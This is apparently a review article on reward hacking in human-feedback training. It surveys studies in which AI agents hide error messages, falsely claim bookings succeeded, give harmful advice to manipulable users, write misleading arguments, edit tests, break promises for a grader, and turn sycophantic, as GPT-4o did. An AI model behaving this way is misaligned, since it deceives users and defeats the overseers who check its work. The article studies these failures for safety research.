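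Most of the evidence on checking comes from simulated labellers, and the same work gives a reason to be cautious about them. The person who answered the 1,000 comparisons had designed the reward formula that produced the simulated answers, but their answers matched the simulated ones only 60.7% of the time, excluding ties.

### Spreading the answers over training

Bewley and Lecue tested the timing of human answers more directly. Their reward model was a tree of yes-or-no questions about the agent's situation, such as whether it was above a certain height. Each path through the tree led to a fixed reward, so they could read off what the model had learned. One participant worked on two tasks, reaching food in a maze with lava and landing a spacecraft, and gave about 600 answers per run, which took roughly an hour.

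In the first run of each task, all the answers came during the first 100 episodes, after which the reward stayed fixed. The agent soon scored well on the learned reward, but its true performance gradually declined. In the maze, the rewarded area was larger than the food, so the agent sometimes stopped just short of it. In the landing task, the model rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the spacecraft crashed.

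They then spread the same number of answers over more of the training. The rewarded area in the maze shrank until it fitted inside the food region, and the landing model learned to penalise fast descents. True performance no longer declined, and almost matched that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. Since the trees show what changed, this is good evidence that the later answers corrected specific errors. But each condition was run only once, and some of the improvement in the second runs may have come from the participant getting better at judging with practice.

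Bewley and Lecue also increased the number of answers per batch over time, the opposite of what Christiano and colleagues did. They reasoned that at a constant rate, clips from early in training would be overrepresented in the comparisons because they are available for longer. With 600 answers over 100 episodes and a batch every ten episodes, their formula gives 5 answers in the first batch and 115 in the last. This schedule allows more human checking for exploits that appear late in training, but an agent can go badly wrong early on if its first reward model is poor. The two projects used different tasks and kinds of reward model, so their results don't show which schedule is better.

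Even with continuing feedback, an agent can hack its reward for a while. Ibarz and colleagues saw the game score drop temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when people's answers contained mistakes. The people in their experiments made mistakes in 5% to 10% of answers, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

So checking shortened these episodes but did not prevent them. A temporary drop in an Atari score hardly matters. A drop in performance matters much more if the agent is acting in the real world, or if training ends during the drop and the developer keeps that version. A developer can guard against keeping a bad version by having people judge the final agent before using it.

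### Repeated relabelling for language models

Developers of chat models face the same problem at a larger scale. The first reward model learns from an early language model's answers, few of which are excellent. As *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains, its high scores can therefore become unreliable, and training pushes the language model toward answers that get high scores.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) used what they called iterated online RLHF, collecting new comparisons of their latest models' answers and retraining on them. They repeated this about once a week, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The new data contained many more high-quality answers, which should help a reward model tell good answers from very good ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting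 models to those trained only on the original data.

That result shows that fresh comparisons made the models better at pleasing crowdworkers, but not how much of the improvement came from less reward hacking. Bai and colleagues also worried that because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, later rounds of comparisons may cover a narrower range of answers. Hopper has the same problem once nearly all of its jumps are catapults.

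Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured over-optimisation across four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people to judge the comparisons, and trained a 410-million-parameter language model against smaller reward models. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions, and they repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

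Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained with every method after the fourth and final round. This is the best controlled evidence that repeated checking is a partial remedy. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen after many more rounds.

They found that reward models trained on all the comparisons so far did much better than those trained only on the latest round, which is a reason to keep the old answers. This is presumably because the latest answers contain little information about mistakes that the agent has already stopped making. Without the old answers, a reward model may start to reward catapults again. Meta kept 1.5 million older comparisons in the training data throughout its work on Llama 2, its 2023 language model. On Atari, Christiano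 and colleagues instead trained only on the latest 3,000 answers so that new ones would carry enough weight.

Wolf and colleagues also got robust results when they restarted from the original language model each round and trained it on the improved reward model. When they continued from a later version, it often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Correcting the reward model is therefore not always enough to correct the agent. Restarting is safer, but it discards earlier training and limits how far the model can move from its starting point.

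Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared several schedules on a language model with 9 billion parameters, again with simulated answers. One version collected all its answers in advance. Another trained new models from scratch after every 25,600 answers. They note that more frequent checks bring larger improvements but soon require too much computing, so they instead made small updates to the existing models after every 64 answers.

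Their full method, which also chose questions according to the reward model's uncertainty, needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match the version that collected 200,000 in advance. By extrapolation, they expect the saving to reach a factor of 1,000 with a million answers. The same labeller answered the questions and judged the results, so the experiment can't reveal exploits that the labeller would miss.

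They also found that earlier methods with continuous updates collapsed after a certain amount of training, even though fresh answers kept arriving. Adding a small positive constant to each training signal for the policy prevented this. Because the fix didn't change the reward model, the collapse may not have been reward hacking, but it shows that continuous feedback doesn't guarantee stable training.

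Repeated relabelling is now normal practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that developers of production systems rarely go through the process just once and keep updating the comparisons, reward models and tests. *RLHF Deciphered* calls the procedure effective but expensive and slow, which limits how often developers can repeat it with real people.

### Could an agent steer its own correction?

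Checking during training gives the agent some influence over what the reward model learns, because people judge what the agent does. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes this its central objection to learning a reward and acting on it at the same time. An agent can get a high reward by doing its task well, but it may also be able to get one by steering the learning towards an easier task.

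Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer. Banking earns 10 points and medicine earns 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who knows this can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. They call such a learning process riggable.

A process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the reward function that it will learn on average. In symbols, the sum

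$$\sum_{h} P(h\mid \pi)\,e(h)$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$, whatever has happened so far. Here $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, $P(h\mid\pi)$ is its probability under that policy, and $e(h)$ is the average reward function that the agent would have learned by the end of it. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, since asking either one gives an even chance of each career.

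An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process in some ways. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards but not the sides. The chance of being rewarded for a White win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent gets its point for losing, which is much easier than winning.

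Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's observations merely reveal those facts. This holds for the child if the parents always agree. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. As a partial converse, they prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward functions, if the set of possible worlds is large enough.

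In a test of these ideas, a simulated robot on a small grid could visit either parent to ask which career to follow, collect money as a banker or pick up a stethoscope as a doctor. Each step lost it 0.1 points, and the mother's answer counted as correct. When both parents would have said "doctor", the robot learned to ask neither. That left its reward function halfway between the two careers, so it took the money and scored 4.9 points by that function. Its true reward was −0.1, while a robot that couldn't influence the learning process went straight to the stethoscope and got 0.9.

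Hopper would do the equivalent if it performed catapults only when nobody was going to see the clip. The early agents couldn't do this because they couldn't tell which clips people would see, and they had little to gain from it. Armstrong and colleagues assume an agent that knows how the learning works and maximises the reward it will have at the end, but the Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues valued a reward $t$ steps ahead at only $0.99^t$ of its size. A reward 1,000 steps away therefore counted for 0.004%. The next human answers could be more than a million steps away, so training under these conditions gives an agent practically no incentive to shape them.

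This reply is convincing for the early experiments, but it depends on the agent having a short horizon and not knowing when people check its work. An agent that knows this and plans over weeks would fit the assumptions of Armstrong and colleagues much more closely. Even an agent that doesn't plan to influence the reward model does so by accident, because any bad behaviour that fools the checkers goes uncorrected.

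Armstrong and colleagues propose making any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent maximise the reward function that people would have taught it if it had followed some fixed default policy. The agent can still affect what people actually say, but that no longer changes its goal. In their grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counted whether or not the robot went to hear it.

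In preference learning, this would remove much of the benefit of checking. If the default policy never performs a catapult, none of the answers that count are about catapults, and the reward model is no better than one trained only on early clips. People can correct new exploits only if their judgements of the agent's actual behaviour change its reward, but this also lets the agent influence its reward. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it is running will "almost certainly be riggable". They suggest seeking a compromise that is almost unriggable but still easy to modify.

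## Studies of misled and mistaken human judges

Periodic human checking corrects a reward model only where the checkers judge correctly. In 2017, people watching clips of the simulated hand mistook its hovering between the camera and the object for a grasp and chose it, so their checking did not correct the reward model.

More comparisons from the same camera would have made things worse. Suppose a real grasp and a hovering hand look identical in the clips. People then prefer either one to a miss, and choose between the two about evenly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an even split means equal rewards. Ten thousand answers would give the same result as a hundred, with less statistical uncertainty. Hovering is easier than grasping, so the agent has no incentive to learn to grasp.

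OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. If people who can see the gap choose the grasp 95% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 3 points higher, and further comparisons become useful again. But somebody first had to notice that the hand wasn't holding anything, which was hard to see in the original clips.

### Teaching the wrong thing

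The people judging the hand wanted it to grasp the object and didn't realise that it wasn't. People can also see everything that matters and still reward behaviour that leads to an outcome they don't want. Showing the person what the clip left out can distinguish these problems. Someone who sees the hand from the side will change their answer, but someone with a mistaken idea of how to teach will probably give the same answer again.

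Ibarz and colleagues found several teaching mistakes in their Atari experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player loses no points for dying, but the human labeller marked down clips in which the character died. The agent became passive, presumably because a character that does little rarely dies. In Pong and Breakout, labellers preferred hitting the ball to scoring, which sometimes gave the agent an incentive to drop the ball. To encourage exploration, labellers also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this created "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless movements.

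All of this would be reasonable advice for a human beginner, who would hear "don't die" and still know that the point is to find treasure. The agent receives only the reward, so a hint about how to play becomes part of the goal.

Human answers led to clearly lower scores than simulated ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Beamrider they led to higher scores, probably because the labeller's hints happened to suit the game. Ibarz and colleagues had only one human-trained reward model per game to analyse, so these cases are examples of what can go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

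Careless mistakes usually do less damage than systematic ones. Ibarz and colleagues made the simulated labeller err at various rates and found that rates of 5% to 10%, similar to those of the human labellers, made little difference in most games. If people choose the better clip in an obvious pair only 90% of the time, their choices still correspond to a reward gap of 2.2 points in its favour. Collecting more answers will average out careless mistakes, but it will reinforce the bias of a labeller who always punishes deaths.

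Montezuma's Revenge was the exception, probably because points are so rare. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 pairs contain points, and the other 950 are ties. If a labeller wrongly picks a winner in 5% of the ties, that makes about 48 false preferences, almost as many as the real ones. The reward model's 10% allowance for random answers covers only part of this, because half of random answers are right by luck.

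People's judgments also depend on the question they are asked. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) studies agents that practise inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. Such an agent can exploit the network's wrong predictions. In the paper's example, one path through a maze reaches the goal in 3 steps by passing through a wall that the network fails to treat as solid, while another takes 7 steps to go around it. Someone asked which path is better at the task may prefer the shortcut, but would probably reject it if asked which path is more realistic.

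The method uses answers about realism to correct the world model instead of a reward model. With 1,600 answers, the share of correct predictions in 10-by-10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. A program that knew the maze's rules supplied the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to either question. The argument is still plausible, and it applies to the backflip. Karl Sims's simulated creatures threw themselves into the air through an error in the collision code, and a person judging only jump height would have picked them.

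### Judges who see only part of what happens

A better camera angle solved the problem with the robot hand, but a judge often can't see everything an agent does. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled a person who sees part of an episode, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the episode with the higher expected reward under that belief. Ordinary preference learning treats these preferences as if the person had seen everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns how good an episode looks rather than how good it is.

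In one example, an agent installs software while the user reads a log. The agent can run the installer normally or add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the program, the user can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

The following numbers are invented. The installation succeeds half the time, and success is worth 10 points. A visible failure costs 4 points, and a hidden one costs 8 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Skipping the installation is worth 0. The last two columns show how good each choice looks on average to a user who suspects a hidden failure behind 20% or 60% of silent logs:

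| Agent's choice | True value | Apparent value, 20% suspicion | Apparent value, 60% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1.6 | −4.8 |
| Install and show errors | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Install and hide errors | 1 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

With a trusting user, training favours hiding errors, although showing them is better. It continues to favour hiding them until the user suspects a hidden failure behind at least half of the logs that show no errors.

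Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent looks better to the user than the best possible policy would, because it makes the user overestimate its results more. Too much suspicion from the user causes a different problem, which they call overjustification. Suppose an installer normally prints nothing when it succeeds, and the user doesn't trust silence. The agent can then earn more reward by printing a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read. The log gives the user a more accurate picture, but the agent does the task less well.

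Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrated both problems with childhood memories in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child whose parents want a clean house can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. He can also keep carrying the broom through the living room so that they see him working, which is overjustification because it takes longer and interrupts their television watching.

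Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must occur if the policy that looks best is not among the best, and none of the best policies looks equally good. The proof assumes that what happens fully determines what the judge sees. A policy's apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals its true value $J$ plus the judge's average overestimate minus the average underestimate:

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar E^{+} - \bar E^{-}.$$

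If a policy looks better than the best one but is actually worse, it must have a higher $\bar E^{+}$ or a lower $\bar E^{-}$ than the best one. An increase in $\bar E^{+}$ is called deceptive inflation, and a decrease in $\bar E^{-}$ is called overjustification. The proof doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone, since trial and error is enough to produce either effect.

One possible remedy is to build the judge's limited view into the learning algorithm. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated judges in four cases where ordinary preference learning had failed, and the modified algorithm found the best policy in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck. In the case that still failed, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had hidden error messages, so the algorithm could not learn from any number of answers that the user valued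 the two differently. The remedy also requires the algorithm to know what the judge believes about what they cannot see. Those beliefs are easy to specify for a simulated judge but very hard to specify for real people, who differ in what they believe.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Judges of language models often have access to everything they need but not enough time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people under these conditions. They trained two language models with 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. For each task, people judged the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training.

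In the reading task, 35 evaluators could see the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), too long for most people to read carefully in that time. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

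For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, a general one trained on the preferences of chatbot users and another trained on human judgements of similar answers. For programming, they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests themselves.

Training raised approval by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points on the reading task and by 14.3 points on programming, while correctness hardly changed. People also became worse at judging the answers:

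| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers that people approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task, spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), and tested those programs a little more. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on actual correctness, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

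The trained reading model produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of those tests. One program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. An earlier program for the same problem had passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was easier to read and its faults were easier to find.

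It is much less certain that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the experiment's code and found two serious problems with the reading task. The training program had cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length, which left too little information to answer some 86% to 88% of the questions. Neither of the two reward models was given the passages, so they could reward correct answers only on the basis of how the argument sounded.

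Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both networks the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. In another run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy barely rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

 

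Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the reward models deliberately, since human judges can't check everything either. But in their paper they had presented the set-up as standard practice and hadn't mentioned the missing passages. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, the programming task or the training with the task-specific reward model, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers still holds for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. It is good evidence that training can make answers more persuasive when the reward can't track correctness, but weak evidence for the same effect when the reward can track it.

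### Singling out the users who can be manipulated

Feedback can also fail because a few judges are much easier to influence than the rest. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model with 8 billion parameters directly on positive and negative ratings, without a separate reward model. The ratings came from users simulated by other language models. After each round of training, they collected new ratings of the latest model's behaviour, so the feedback was online.

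The study covered four kinds of conversation, which were therapy-like talks, bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed with an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Collecting fresh feedback in every round encouraged this behavior, which is a case of deceptive inflation.

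Williams and colleagues also tried a version of the therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users would reward harmful advice. The model learned to identify those users from notes about each user's character and give them such advice, while treating the others properly. In one test, a chef called Mateo wrote that he kept shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

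Periodic checks could easily miss this manipulation. A checker who reads conversations with ordinary users finds nothing wrong, and the manipulated users approve of what they get. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal it either. The model trained with 2% manipulable users scored about the same as the original.

Of two attempted remedies, mixing in ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up 75% of the data. The other, having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

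The experiment used simulated users, and labels such as "gullible" made the targets unusually easy to find. Follow-up tests suggest that a model can also find targets from subtler clues, but half of the users in those tests were exploitable. Paid annotators are also harder to target than users, because the model normally knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer.

### How far do aids to human judges help?

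If people judge badly because they lack information or time, another AI system might help them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by asking people whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. Individually, people were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7%.

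The AI fact-checker was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Using human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested ways to help people with the hard sentences. Showing them the search results and quotations that the AI had found raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict removed the benefit, because people did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. With the quotations alone and a majority vote on the hard sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

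As people gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped. People were now less accurate when they saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, than when they worked alone. The sentences also came from ordinary use of Gemini, not from a model that had been trained against these judges, so the test doesn't show how well the aid would withstand reward hacking.

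Other tests found that simply consulting an AI system does little to help human judges. In the two human studies of *Confirmation bias* (2025), the assisted groups had no overall advantage. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, looks more promising. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

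Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single adviser, who argued for either the right or the wrong answer, made no significant difference. Judges chose between two answers, so even after a debate they did only modestly better than chance. With a weighted vote among several judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

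Replacing the people with weaker language models gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Developers who need thousands of judgements would like to automate them to reduce costs.

These experiments measured how well people judge fixed arguments, but an agent in training can adapt to its judge. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 that used debate for training. In one, debate led to less reward hacking than standard training on AI feedback. In the other, a weaker language model judged the debates. Accuracy on mathematical problems improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

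## Observations of deployed and frontier language models

Most published evidence of reward hacking in language models concerns agents that cheat automatic checks, such as the tests a program has to pass, and only a small part concerns models trained on people's approval. A person who notices that an agent has edited a test will usually reject the change at once, but people can like a flattering answer even after reading it carefully.

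### Flattery in GPT-4o

The best-documented case involving people's approval is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic in harmful ways, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

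Suppose, as an invented example, that a flattering answer scores 1 point less than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points more on user ratings. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, flattery loses 0.4 points overall ($0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 2$). If their weight rises to 40% and both signals stay the same, flattery gains 0.2 points, and training starts to favour it.

The ratings probably accurately reflected what users liked at the time. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user rates an answer soon after reading it, before finding out whether the advice was good. The human judgement was at fault, as it was with the robot hand that seemed to grasp an object.

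The episode is good evidence that a deployed model became sycophantic after a change to its rewards, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal, rather than another change, caused the flattery. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither account reports a training run that left out only that signal. Neither account specifies whether OpenAI trained a reward model on the ratings or used them in some other way.

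OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good before its release, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. They were unlikely to reveal that users were approving of the wrong thing, because they relied on much the same approval as the new reward signal.

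The best warning came from OpenAI's own expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release. Some said this model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to the testers' vague warning, and later called this the wrong decision.

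After the release, OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time.

People noticed the problem both before and after the release, but those who checked the model beforehand had no authority to stop the update. Human checking after the release took only days, but by then the update had already been tested on the public. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let some volunteers try new versions early.

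The flattery was also unusually easy to notice because it affected ordinary conversations. A model that misbehaved only with a few susceptible users, as one did in a study with simulated users, could have passed the same checks and stayed in use much longer.

### Cheating on automatic tests

Most other reports from 2025 and 2026 concern agents that write code or carry out tasks on a computer. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute all cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. That figure depends on the loopholes in that version as well as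 on the model.

These cases show that capable models exploit faulty tests, but they provide little evidence about errors in a reward model trained on human comparisons. Automatic rewards in training might have taught a model to cheat, or the model might have found the loophole while trying to finish the task.

User reports cover both kinds of problem but don't give reliable rates. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 published reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 9.1% of them as sycophancy, 6.0% as reward hacking and 1.2% as test tampering, and one report can have several labels. Nobody has verified the incidents. The reports come from places such as GitHub and Hacker News, where programmers are probably overrepresented. A "sycophancy" label describes what the model did but doesn't establish that training on human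 approval caused it.

Cheating can also spread between agents without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked on tasks with automatic checks and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

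Rejecting the cheat gave only limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. The rejection only added a label to a record that also showed the other agents how to cheat, whereas preference learning uses rejected clips for retraining.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

A model that isn't cheating can still pay attention to how it will be graded. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a way to measure this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a program that scores a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use.

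Reward hacking is a kind of behaviour, whereas reward-seeking is about what the behaviour depends on. Neither implies the other, according to a summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). A model may have learned to skip every difficult test out of habit, without reasoning about the grader. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

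Reward-seeking is hard to observe when the grader rewards what the developer intends, because a model that follows either one gives the same answer. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and measured whether its behaviour changed too. They trained it on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers in which the grader had a particular preference. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise it as a test.

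The documents described only what people and graders wanted, never how an AI model responded, so the model couldn't just imitate an example. But there was another difficulty. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may conclude that users like it as well, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers solved this by giving the grader and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, opposite preferences. They trained two copies of the same model, one on each arrangement, and calculated the gap

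$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Here $R$ is how often a copy shows behaviour $f$. In the first copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite. In the second copy's documents, $G$ and $D$ swap preferences. A large positive gap means that behaviour follows the grader's preference.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the user-pleasing model, which seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that model rather than the measure. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the check less convincing.

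They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. They tested it on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest versions. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed much less change, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to any authority. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

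In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but couldn't finish its coding task without it. One copy of the model had documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
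|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief about the grader made the odds of a broken promise about 68 times as high for the late version, but only doubled them for the early version. The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. It stopped when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

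Training a model to hack also made it more reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. The average gap on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first model seems to have learned something broader than that.

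These experiments used an automatic code grader. They didn't test beliefs about reward models trained on human preferences, though the definition covers those too. The study also followed a single training run, and the versions without safety training may differ a good deal from the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in another model could mean either little reward-seeking or unsuitable documents.

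Even so, the results affect how much a developer can conclude from a good test score. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to do what is intended for its own sake or to do whatever it believes is rewarded. If either type would pass an obvious honesty test 95% of the time, passing leaves the chance of each at 50%. If the first type would pass a well-disguised test 95% of the time but the reward-seeking type only 40% of the time, passing raises the chance of the first type to about 70% ($0.95/(0.95+0.40)$). These numbers are invented, but in general a test helps distinguish the two types only to the extent that they behave differently on it.

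Training has the same problem. If a developer penalises a reward-seeking model for behaving badly, the penalty may teach it only what the grader dislikes in that situation.

### The December 2026 cheating rates

On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of test results for 20 models. The launch soon led to headlines that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The tracker measures reward hacking as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

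| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

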